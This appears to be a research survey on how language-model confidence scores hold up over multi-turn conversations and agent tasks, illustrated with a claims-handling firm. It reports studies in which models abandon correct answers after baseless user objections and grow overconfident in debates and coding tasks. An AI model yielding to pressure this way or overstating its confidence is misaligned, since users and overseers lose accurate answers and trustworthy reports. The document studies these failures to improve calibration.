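| Verbal confidence | 22.0%, 41.7% | 43.6%, 58.2% | 26.4%, 30.9% |
| P(True) | 22.9%, 32.5% | 31.4%, 38.3% | 25.7%, 27.4% |

Calibration got worse in every case after the user objected. On two further question sets, it got worse in 21 of 24 cases. Sequence likelihood on Llama had the best calibration before the objection and worsened the most.

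A confidence score can become miscalibrated without changing if the answers become less accurate. Suppose 100 answers all have a score of 0.70 and 70 of them are right. After the user objects, the model changes 22 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 2 wrong ones, so 50 are right. If the scores stay at 0.70, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.20. Llama also changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

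Among Llama conversations in which sequence likelihood rose after the user objected, an average of 23.7% had gone from a right answer to a wrong one. The firm therefore can't take a higher second score as a sign that the new answer is better.

### Scoring the new answer without the conversation

Part of the problem is that the text before an answer can change its sequence likelihood even when the answer stays the same, as Kim and Kang's experiment showed. Zhang and colleagues tried leaving out the conversation in between, scoring each later answer as if the model had given it directly in reply to the original question.

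The ECE of sequence likelihood stayed between 7.0% and 9.4% on Llama for all five turns of the conversation. It was also fairly steady on Qwen (20% to 25%) and Gemma (9% to 11%). A possible explanation is that a model that gives in usually switches to an answer it would have been unlikely to give unprompted, so that answer gets a low score.

The firm could do this without training anything, as long as it can see the token probabilities. But the method would also leave out real evidence. If the customer had sent a repair invoice that justified a larger payment, the new answer could be right and still score badly against the original question.

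The results from later turns need some caution because the researchers ended each conversation once the model changed its answer. Turns three to five therefore include only conversations in which the model had kept its answer until then.

### A probe with a separate target for each turn

MTCal (multi-turn calibration), the probe that did best on first answers in this study, is a small two-layer network. It takes the language model's final-layer internal state, averaged over all input tokens, and outputs a confidence score. MTCal does not change the language model.

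Training can't minimise ECE at each turn directly, because it relies on small adjustments that each reduce the error a little, and sorting answers into bins makes the error jump rather than change smoothly. MTCal instead uses a substitute target for each answer. It sorts the training answers from each turn into bins by sequence likelihood, and an answer's target is the share of right answers in its bin. Training minimises the squared difference between this target and the probe's score, averaged so that every conversation counts equally, however many turns it has.

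For example, first answers with a likelihood between 0.8 and 0.9 might be right 85% of the time, while second answers in the same range might be right only 60% of the time. The probe learns to output 0.85 for the first group and 0.60 for the second.

With Llama on TriviaQA, MTCal had an ECE of 5.0% at the first turn and 2.3% at the second, compared with 6.4% and 26.4% for sequence likelihood. MTCal's ECE stayed below 10% at both turns for all three models and all three question sets. A version of the probe with targets pooled across turns still had an ECE of 21.3% at the second turn, so using separate targets for each turn explains most of the improvement.

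If the probe hit every target exactly, it would amount to recalibrating sequence likelihood separately at each turn, which a firm could do more simply with a lookup table. Zhang and colleagues did not compare MTCal with such a table. Recalibrating this way also would not help rank the answers within a turn. Over all turns, MTCal had a Brier score of 0.200 and sequence likelihood had 0.222, a much smaller gain than the ECE figures suggest.

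The probe reads the whole conversation, so it can use information that its targets don't contain. In one conversation, Llama correctly named Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster and kept that answer through two objections, while MTCal's score rose from 0.65 to 0.69 and then 0.75. When Llama switched to Henry of Grosmont, the score fell to 0.44.

A probe trained on TriviaQA worked almost as well on the two other question sets. But the training and test conversations used the same eight messages, so the study did not test MTCal on kinds of pressure it had not been trained on. A customer who argued at length or invented a regulation might affect the score differently.

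The objections also came at random, but in practice people probably object more often when an answer is wrong. Suppose 700 of 1,000 first answers are right, and customers object to 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. They then object to 70 right answers and 180 wrong ones, so only 28% of the disputed answers are right. A probe trained on random objections would estimate 70%, and would be overconfident whenever the model stood by a disputed answer. The firm would have to train the probe on its own customers' conversations.

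### Using the score to choose words

ConfChat, from the same study, uses MTCal's score to choose tokens as the model writes. At each step it takes the five most probable next tokens and rates each one as 0.4 times its probability plus 0.6 times the MTCal score that would result from choosing it. From the second turn on, it does this twice, once for the original question and once for the current conversation. It adds the two ratings for any token on both lists and picks the token with the highest total.

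The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work for the question of which planet is closest to Earth on average. The model has correctly answered "Mercury", and the user has objected.

| Word | Rating from the question alone | Rating after the objection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.70 | 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44 | 1.14 |
| Venus | 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58 | 0.90 |

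After the user objects, the model alone would choose "Venus", with a probability of 0.7. ConfChat keeps "Mercury" because it still counts the ratings from the original question.

In the experiments, ConfChat raised the accuracy of first answers by an average of 1.3 points and kept Llama's accuracy fairly stable in later turns. The method has to run the model on every candidate token and needs access to the model's internal state, which rules out most commercial models. It also pulls the model back towards its first answer even when that answer was wrong. None of the eight messages was designed to supply the right answer, so the study can't show whether a model using ConfChat would still accept a valid correction.

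### Scores that move in opposite directions

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separates the user's objection from any answer the user names. Qwen2.5 7B answered 200 TriviaQA questions, 119 of them correctly. Tran kept these first answers and varied only the user's next message.

| The user's message | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the answer is wrong | 71 | 12 | 30.0% |
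| Names a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | 21.5% |
| Does both | 30 | 0 | 44.5% |

After a bare objection, the model abandoned 60% of its right answers. It also corrected a few wrong ones, so the objection seems to have made the model change its answers without steering it toward any particular one. The model lost fewer right answers when the user both objected and named a wrong answer than when the user did only one of these, which shows how much the result depends on wording.

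Tran then compared four confidence scores on the same conversations, using the message that did both.

| Score | ECE before, after | AUROC before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 50%, 38% | 0.56, 0.73 |
| Sequence likelihood | 23%, 41% | 0.85, 0.63 |
| Probe trained on first answers | 12%, 26% | 0.85, 0.65 |
| P(True) | 22%, 20% | 0.85, 0.86 |

The lower ECE for verbal confidence is not a real improvement. Average stated confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.10 while accuracy fell from 59% to 44%, so the model was about 30 points underconfident both times. The probe's decline supports including later turns in training, as MTCal does.

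In Tran's comparison, P(True) ranked answers as well after the objection as before it, which would make it the best choice for the claims firm. But Zhang and colleagues, using the same model and the same source of questions, found that its calibration error rose from 31% to 38%. They also found that the calibration of verbal confidence got worse, whereas Tran found that its error fell. The two studies used different messages and elicited the scores differently, and Tran's comparison covers just one small model. A firm would have to test P(True) on its own conversations before relying on it.

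### Why models both cling to answers and abandon them

Chatbots can insist on a wrong answer in one conversation and abandon a right one in another. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) trace this to two separate tendencies. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and measured its confidence using the recalibrated probabilities of the two options.

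A second prompt then presented advice from a fictitious language model. It listed the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and indicated that the adviser agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer hidden. In half the runs the prompt also showed Gemma's first answer, and in the other half it showed "xx" instead. A language model has no memory beyond its prompt, so in the "xx" runs Gemma had no trace of its earlier choice, a condition researchers can't create with people.

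Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was shown and 32.5% when it was hidden. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 points, although it added no new information. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that chatbots are more confident in an answer that appears as their own.

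The second tendency is to overreact to criticism. If the model has confidence $p$ in its answer and an adviser who is right with probability $a$ disagrees, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

With $p = 0.80$ and $a = 0.70$, confidence should fall to 0.63 when the adviser disagrees, and the model should keep its answer. On average, Gemma's confidence moved 2.6 times as far as the rule allows after disagreement. In this example, that would take it to about 0.37, and the model would switch. When the adviser agreed, confidence moved only 1.1 times as far as it should.

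An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question does no better than a coin flip, so its disagreement is the closest case to an objection without evidence. Under the rule, this advice should leave Gemma's confidence unchanged. But when the adviser disagreed and Gemma could not see its own first answer, Gemma switched answers about half the time, even when its initial confidence was 0.77.

The table shows how far Gemma's average confidence in its first answer was above or below the level that Bayes' rule gives.

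| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

An ordinary argument with a chatbot resembles the condition in the bottom right cell, since the model can see its own answer and the user disagrees. The average error there is small only because the two tendencies partly cancel. If the claims firm wants a second opinion from the same model, it would do better to ask again without showing the first answer, since Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right in that condition.

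Kumaran and colleagues also found both tendencies in Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-preview was also more likely to keep an answer it could see, but its probabilities were not available. Preference training could have taught these models to defer to others, but deference alone would also make them overreact to agreement, which Gemma hardly did.

### Debates that only one side can win

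A model in a formal debate can't give in, because the organiser has assigned it a side. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

Exactly one side wins each debate, so two well-calibrated debaters with the same information should state chances of winning that add up to 100%, such as 70% and 30%. Even if the total differs in a particular debate, half of all debaters win, so the average stated chance across all well-calibrated debaters must be 50%. An average above 50% shows overconfidence without anyone having to judge who won.

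| Debate | After the opening | After the rebuttal | After the closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told that the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

When different models debated, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to 146% on average at the start and 167% at the end. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides ended with an estimate of 75% or higher. Even the estimates of models that had been told the correct figure was 50% drifted above it.

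Each side estimated its chance of winning before reading the opponent's latest speech, when it had just seen its own best arguments but not the reply. That could explain some optimism, but a calibrated debater would allow for the opponent's unread speech. Human college debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, with an average estimate of 65%, although their estimates varied much more.

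Unlike a customer who simply complains, the opponents in these debates offered real arguments, and the models estimated their chance of winning instead of their chance of being right. The models were also playing a role and gained nothing by stating an accurate number. Still, the results show that disagreement doesn't always lower a model's confidence. A model that keeps writing in defence of a position can become more confident in it, which resembles Gemma's response to seeing its own answer.

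### Reminding a model how confident it was

A model that abandons right answers too easily might do better if it could see how confident it was. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Firm or Fickle?* with GPT-4o on 700 multiple-choice questions. The model faced eight objections in random order, similar to those that Zhang and colleagues used later. The method, confidence-aware response generation, computes a score for each answer and writes it beside that answer in the conversation, so the model can read it before replying to the next objection. Accuracy over the eight rounds averaged 74.8% with the scores and 71.3% without them.

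In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found no such benefit with GPT-5.1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They started only from questions the model had answered correctly. As a control, they also replaced the real scores with random numbers.

| Score beside earlier answers | Average accuracy over eight objections |
|---|---|
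| None | 98.5% |
| Computed from the final answer | 98.3% |
| Computed from the whole response | 98.4% |
| Random number from 0.5 to 1 | 98.9% |

One argument is that long reasoning makes a model confident in its answer whether or not the answer is right. The confidence scores averaged 93.5% and had an AUROC of 0.57, so they hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. When the user disagreed, the model was most likely to abandon the answers with the lowest scores.

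There is too little data to establish this explanation. GPT-5.1 kept almost all its right answers anyway, so the method had little to improve, and the AUROC is based on few wrong answers. Elsewhere the paper reports that GPT-5.1 had 98.9% accuracy both without scores and with random ones. The model abandoned 9.3% of its least confident answers and 6.2% of its most confident ones, a difference of only about six conversations. GPT-4o gave up about 9% of its right answers under the same objections, so the method had more room to help.

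The scoring formula could also explain the high values. Both studies used the length-normalised likelihood of five tokens, four for the fixed phrase "The correct answer:" and one for the chosen option. The four fixed tokens probably have probabilities close to 1, so an option with a probability of only 0.5 would get a score of $0.5^{1/5} = 0.87$, and a score of 93.5% would correspond to an option probability of about 0.71. The formula would produce high, tightly bunched scores even for a model that did no reasoning.

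GPT-4o's scores were also bunched, averaging about 97% or more in seven of the eight rounds. Repeatedly including these high scores in the model's input may have made it less likely to change its answers in general, without indicating which ones were worth defending. *Firm or Fickle?* reports no test with random or constant numbers, which could have separated the two explanations.

Asking a model to state its confidence may make it easier to persuade. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) had models rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer while a user tried to persuade them. In 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, models that rated their confidence resisted persuasion less well than models that gave only answers. Before a model gave in, its stated confidence usually fell round by round, from an average of 4.2. The firm could use a falling score as a warning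 that a model is about to change its answer, but asking for the score may make that change more likely.

### What researchers have tested on newer models

The calibration results after a user objects come from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The experiments with advice used mainly Gemma 3 12B, and the debates used models from early 2025. Larger and newer models usually give up their answers less often. Of the nine reasoning models that Li, Krishnan and Padman tested, seven kept an average accuracy of 95% to 99% on questions they had first answered correctly. DeepSeek R1 fell to 90% and Claude 4.5 to 86%, both below GPT-4o's 91%. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective forms of pressure on every model.

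*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) collected 32,340 replies in which 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, responded to objections. GPT-5.2 abandoned its original claim in 0.8% of its replies, while an older 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 40%. A third of all replies contained an apology, but 59% of those apologetic replies kept the original claim, so the claims firm can't detect a changed answer by looking for apologetic wording.

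Neither study includes the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, and Alnasser and colleagues recorded no confidence scores. Their results still give some reason for optimism, because a model that rarely changes its answers loses little accuracy. If objections turn 1% of a model's answers from right to wrong and its scores don't change, its ECE can rise by at most one percentage point. The scores might still change, as they did in the debates, so the firm would have to measure them before and after objections.

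## Confidence as a conversation grows longer

A good confidence score should respond to new information, not to the length of the conversation. Many of the claims firm's customers will never dispute an answer, but will add a detail, ask for an explanation or write "thanks, one moment". Only some of these messages contain information that bears on the claim. If a customer mentions that another driver hit their parked car, that detail justifies higher confidence about who was at fault, whereas a "thanks" only makes the conversation longer.

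### Guessing games with hints

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* tested this with guessing games created by two language models. One model knew a secret answer and gave a helpful hint at every turn. The other guessed after each hint and judged whether other answers were still possible. The game ended when the second model guessed correctly and judged that no other answer was possible.

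In one game, the secret was usually an everyday object, such as a television, and the hints were answers to yes-or-no questions. In the other, the secret was a city, and the hints were answers to open questions. For example, the first four hints for Bogor, Indonesia, were that it is in Asia, is inland, has a tropical climate and is in the southeast of the continent.

The researchers kept 226 object games, averaging about eight turns, and 223 city games, averaging about seven. They showed these fixed conversations to four models: the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. After each hint, the model made its own guess, and the researchers computed several confidence scores for that guess.

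One new score, P(Sufficient), works like P(True), except that the prompt asks whether the information so far is enough to conclude that the proposed answer is correct. After the hints "Asia" and "inland", a guess of Bogor would be right, but many other cities would also fit, so the score should be low.

### What confidence should do as evidence accumulates

Zhang and colleagues set two requirements. The first is that confidence should match accuracy at every stage of a conversation. Because conversations differ in length, they measure the stage as a fraction, so the fourth of eight turns is at 0.5. They sort all guesses into $B$ stages and compute

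$$\text{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of right guesses at stage $b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. The ordinary ECE groups answers by confidence instead. Grouping by stage can hide errors that cancel out. If 20 of 100 guesses at one stage are right, a score of 0 for those 20 and 0.25 for the 80 wrong ones averages 0.20, so the measured error is zero even though the ranking is backwards.

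The second requirement is that confidence should rise as hints accumulate. Kendall's $\tau$ measures this by comparing every pair of turns in a conversation. It is the number of pairs in which the later score is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs, so it equals 1 when the score rises at every turn. Scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 form six pairs, of which five rise and one falls, so $\tau$ is 4/6, or 0.67.

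Even a perfectly calibrated guesser would sometimes break the second requirement. Suppose the guesser gives Lisbon a 60% chance and four inland cities 10% each. A hint that the city is inland rules out Lisbon and leaves the other four at 25% each, so confidence in the best guess falls from 60% to 25%. A hint that the city is on the coast would have raised it to 100%. The average over both cases is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 25% = 70%, up from 60% before the hint. A useful hint can therefore lower a calibrated guesser's confidence in a single game, but not on average over many games.

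### Overconfidence in early guesses

The table shows the InfoECE of four scores in the city game.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 74.9% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 67.0% |
| Self-consistency | 38.1% | 56.9% | 50.5% | 68.9% |
| P(True) | 67.1% | 80.0% | 37.9% | 57.6% |
| P(Sufficient) | 35.2% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 28.3% |

Llama 70B guessed the right city only 19% of the time because most guesses came before the hints had narrowed the choice. P(True) had an error of 80.0%, almost as high as the error of about 81% that would result from scoring every guess at 100%. P(Sufficient) had an error of 5.3% on the same guesses.

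P(Sufficient) also rose more steadily than most other scores. With Qwen 72B, its $\tau$ was 0.84, compared with 0.13 for self-consistency. But a score can rise steadily and still be much too high throughout, as P(Sufficient)'s 28.3% error with that model shows.

The design of the games probably helped P(Sufficient). Every game ended when a model had judged the evidence sufficient and the answer was right, so sufficiency and correctness coincided at the end. The researchers also discarded games that the second model never solved. A claims conversation, by contrast, may end with an essential document still missing, or include a false statement by the customer.

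P(Sufficient) had a smaller advantage, or none, on two sets of quiz questions in which the clues point to a single answer from the start but get easier. A model may recognise a musician from an obscure first clue, in which case its confidence should be high at once. With Llama 8B, self-consistency had errors of 11% and 19% on these sets, compared with 24% and 34% for P(Sufficient). The firm could use P(Sufficient) to decide when to ask a customer for more documents, but it would need to test the score before using it to accept answers.

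### Hints that contain no information

Each turn in these games adds evidence, so a confidence score could do well simply by rising with the number of turns. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues replaced the latest hint with an uninformative one, such as that the city has people living in it. Confidence should stay about the same after such a hint. The table shows average confidence in the city game before the hint, after an uninformative hint and after the real one.

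| Model | P(True): before, empty, real | P(Sufficient): before, empty, real |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6%, 85.4%, 83.3% | 44.2%, 45.9%, 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.2%, 88.1%, 95.2% | 14.3%, 3.0%, 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.7%, 35.9%, 50.0% | 41.4%, 20.0%, 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.0%, 66.6%, 81.3% | 65.0%, 53.2%, 52.0% |

An empty hint raised P(True) by 14.6 points with Qwen 72B and by 11.8 points with Llama 8B, where the real hint raised it by less. A few pleasantries from a customer could similarly raise an answer's confidence score above the firm's threshold.

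But with the other two models, the empty hint had no significant effect on P(True), and in the object game it lowered P(True) by about four points on average. Across 40 comparisons covering five scores, four models and both games, empty hints changed confidence significantly in 18 cases and real hints in 27. Some of the 18 changes were decreases, so extra length does not reliably make models more confident.

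P(Sufficient) often fell after an empty hint. The researchers count this in its favour, but the model had as much evidence as before, so the fall from 14.3% to 3.0% with Llama 70B is also an error, though a safer one for the firm than overconfidence.

With Qwen 72B, P(Sufficient) fell by about the same amount after both kinds of hint, so it did not distinguish information from filler. These are averages over many games, so the Lisbon example can't explain the fall after real hints. The fall may still have improved calibration, because the starting score of 65.0% was probably much too high for a model that guessed the right city only 16% of the time.

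### The same hints in a summary

A firm might shorten a long conversation by replacing it with a summary. Zhang and colleagues tested this by condensing the hints into a sentence or two. With Llama 70B in the object game, accuracy fell only slightly, from 33.9% to 32.3%, but average P(Sufficient) fell from 34.8% to 15.3%. The average score went from about 1 point above accuracy to 17 points below it.

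The paper's appendix reports that summaries improved this model's calibration, cutting the InfoECE of P(Sufficient) from 40% to 10%. An error of 10% is hard to reconcile with a 17-point gap between average confidence and accuracy. The appendix probably swaps the figures for the two Llama models, since the values it gives for this model before summarising closely match the main results for the other. This casts doubt on its conclusion that summaries help larger models but harm smaller ones. A firm that starts summarising its conversations should recalibrate its scores.

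### Five turns of neutral questions

In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) tested whether models become more confident as they build on their own earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered a question and then four follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. In a control condition, each model answered the same question in five independent sessions.

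Average stated confidence changed far less than calibration error between the first and fifth turns. Claude's confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points, GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 and Gemini's rose by 0.1. Only Claude's change was statistically significant, and Harshavardhan had predicted a rise.

| Model | ECE at turns 1 to 5 of one conversation | ECE in separate sessions 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.352, 0.115, 0.344, 0.076, 0.320 | 0.292, 0.055, 0.059, 0.095, 0.112 |
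| GPT-5.2 | 0.355, 0.196, 0.484, 0.059, 0.629 | 0.354, 0.123, 0.077, 0.084, 0.144 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.331, 0.199, 0.332, 0.066, 0.333 | 0.327, 0.005, 0.006, 0.006, 0.005 |

The second session starts with the same information as the first, so Gemini's error should not fall from 0.327 to 0.005. This counts against Harshavardhan's interpretation of the right-hand column as a natural improvement in calibration that a continuing conversation prevents.

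A fault in the grading is more likely. Gemini's average confidence changed by only 0.2 points between the first and last sessions, so the change in ECE must have come from which answers were marked right. The test used 15 questions per model, five of them open-ended with no single right answer. If a model states nearly 100% confidence on all 15, its ECE is about 0.33 when the grader marks those five wrong and close to zero when the grader marks all 15 right. Gemini's two values are almost exactly these. Inconsistent grading could also explain why the error swings up and down within a single conversation.

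The finding about Claude is also weak. Nearly all of its fall in confidence came from the five open-ended questions, where the average drop was 9.4 points. Those questions have no right answers, so nobody can tell whether the lower confidence was an error or an improvement. One of the follow-ups was not neutral, because it asked what the model was most and least confident about. According to the method description, this prompt also produced the confidence figure. It appeared only once per conversation, so it is unclear how the study measured confidence at both the first and fifth turns.

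On factual questions, average stated confidence did not change in any of the three models, but it was already close to 100% and had little room to rise.

### Repeated questions and irrelevant text

Tran, who compared four confidence scores in experiments on objections, also had Qwen2.5 7B answer again after no one had objected or added anything. The model corrected none of its wrong answers and changed five right ones to wrong ones, so accuracy fell from 59.5% to 57.0%. Whether the model appeared to gain or lose confidence depended on the score: verbal confidence fell by an average of 10 percentage points, sequence likelihood rose by 14, the score from a probe trained on first answers rose by 15, and P(True) changed by less than one.

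Sequence likelihood probably rises because an answer already in the conversation is easy to predict. This fits the view that confidence measures consistency. The probe's score also rose on answers that were wrong both times. Of 81 errors that remained after the first repeated question, the model had corrected only three by the tenth turn, despite further repetition.

Not all of these changes carry over to other models. Verbal confidence fell consistently only with Qwen2.5 7B, and it rose with Microsoft's Phi-4. In a follow-up test, P(True) stayed within three points on the four other models.

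*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) is the best-controlled test of how context length affects confidence, because it holds the model's reasoning fixed. The researchers had Alibaba's Qwen3 32B solve mathematics problems, cut off the last 64 tokens of its reasoning and asked how confident it was in its partial solution. They then placed unrelated text before the problem and asked again with the same reasoning.

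| Text before the problem | Share of solutions with the highest confidence rating |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 68.0% |
| 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 90.4% |
| An unrelated problem and its solution | 78.4% |

The increase was much smaller when the model gave a number from 0 to 99 instead of a phrase. The share of scores at the maximum of 99 rose from 85.9% to 90.4% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare.

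Rodionov and colleagues did not measure calibration, so the higher ratings may have been more accurate. Other models in their study solved more than 90% of the same problems, and if Qwen3 32B did as well, giving only 62.0% of its solutions a top rating may have been too cautious. But adding a Shakespeare play to the prompt gives no reason to be more confident in a calculation. A vendor that earns money from high scores could exploit the effect by adding irrelevant text to the prompt.

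Higher confidence may also lead a model to check its work less. When the researchers let the model continue its reasoning for 64 tokens, it finished within that limit in 46% of cases with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare added, compared with 21% without them. With the added text, it also less often wrote "wait" and "alternatively", which usually introduce a second look.

With 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, all five models in the main experiment reasoned more briefly about Olympiad-level mathematics problems and solved fewer of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell only from 82.8% to 80.3%. These experiments can't show whether the change in confidence caused the loss of accuracy, but the two together are risky for anyone who uses confidence scores to decide which answers to accept.

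Removing the irrelevant text improved accuracy. Google's Gemma 4 31B solved 67.0% of the problems with the Shakespeare text and 72.7% without it. When the researchers prompted it to recheck its existing reasoning, accuracy rose to 68.3% with the text still there and to 71.8% with it removed. The firm could similarly show the model only the relevant parts of a conversation, but this could leave out real evidence, as could scoring an answer against the original question alone.

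### Dozens of turns and very long contexts

No study from 2026 appears to track the calibration of factual answers over dozens of turns. The guessing games last seven or eight turns on average, and Tran's ten-turn test tracked errors, not calibration.

In the closest work, *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) ran conversations of 20 and 40 exchanges with six open models from Google and Meta. In the first half of each conversation, the prompt either supplied both words of a pair or left the model to make up the second. In the second half, the model had to identify whether the prompt or the model itself had supplied each second word, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

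When each word pair had its own short conversation, confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In the long conversations, the average difference was 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Feedback after each answer could make confidence an even worse guide to correctness. In the 20-exchange conversations, it helped Llama 3.3 70B identify the source of a word more accurately, but the AUROC of its confidence was 0.34, meaning wrong answers tended to get higher ratings than right ones.

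This task tests memory of a conversation rather than knowledge of facts. This matters to the claims firm because a model that has guessed the date of an accident might later treat the guess as something the customer reported. However, the results do not isolate the effect of length, because the long conversations also put a delay between seeing a word and identifying its source, and going from 20 to 40 exchanges lowered confidence only slightly. Ranjan and colleagues also left the maximum context length at the software's default, so if a conversation exceeded that limit, the model may have lost access to the earliest word pairs.

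Most studies of much longer inputs measure only accuracy, and their results differ. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Accuracy was lower on the longer documents for every model but one, which did badly at both lengths. DeepSeek V3.1, the most accurate model at 128,000 tokens, fell from 95.5% to 90.5%.

In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), every model recalled 98% to 100% of the facts it needed from inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, recall began to depend on the text's format. Anthropic's Claude Haiku recalled 38% of the facts from plain text and 82% to 87% from three other formats. Some newer models can handle even longer inputs. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 44.2% of a set of puzzles with about 99,000 tokens of context and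 42.0% with about 790,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

DeepSeek's accuracy fell by only five percentage points, but its error rate more than doubled, from 4.5% to 9.5%. If the firm had set its threshold using short documents and the confidence scores stayed the same on long ones, it could accept about twice as many wrong answers as it expected.

Length can also affect calibration within a single answer. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), the ECE of a score based on average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of long answers to more than 0.5 near the end. After recalibration that groups scores into bins, the error was instead high in the opening part and much lower afterwards. The firm could try this recalibration on long conversations, but staff would first need to grade enough answers from late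 turns, which are likely to be much rarer than first answers.

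## Confidence over long tasks done by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a search or editing a file, reads the result and chooses the next action. Suppose the claims firm replaces its chatbot with an agent that handles each claim from start to finish. The agent reads the customer's documents, looks up the policy, asks for a missing invoice, works out the payment and drafts the decision letter. The agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of steps, and a complicated claim may take dozens of steps.

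### What the score has to predict

A confidence score can be accurate for a single step and still be a poor guide to whether the whole task is done correctly. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, each step is right 98% of the time, and any one error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the agent completes only about 55% of such tasks correctly (0.98³⁰). Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use a product of this kind to explain why confidence at the last step can be too high. The chance that every step succeeds can't exceed the chance that the least reliable step succeeds, and the last step is often not the least reliable.

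Most real tasks are more forgiving, because an agent can notice a mistake and repair it, and because several routes may lead to the same result. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues that for this reason a "correct step" has no clear definition in a long task. The score should instead estimate

$$P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the whole task succeeds and $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$. The scores at step 5 and step 25 then refer to the same event, and only the evidence differs.

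Many systems still collect a score for each step and combine them into one. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to do this: taking the last score, the average or the lowest. For steps scored at 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95, these give 0.95, 0.82 and 0.60. Changing the formula did little to improve calibration. With an ordinary agent on simulated household tasks, the ECE was 0.31 for the last score, 0.29 for the average and 0.26 for the lowest. On a simulated shopping site, all three were between 0.33 and 0.34.

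### Coding agents before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to predict success on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each task describes a fault or missing feature in real software, and the agent has to write a patch, a set of code changes. The required patches average 107 lines across four files, and tests determine whether a patch works.

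A separate run of the same model made each prediction. Before the work, it received the task and the existing code; during the work, the trajectory so far; and afterwards, the finished patch and the changed code. It could read files but not run anything, including the tests.

| Model | Success rate | Predicted before | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
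| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The predictions fell during the work on successful and failed attempts alike, so the drop was of little use for spotting failures. Average confidence on successes stayed within five percentage points of average confidence on failures throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly further on successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on failures. Confidence may have fallen on every attempt because an unfinished patch looks incomplete even if it will eventually work, and because the prompt told the model to look for signs of confusion.

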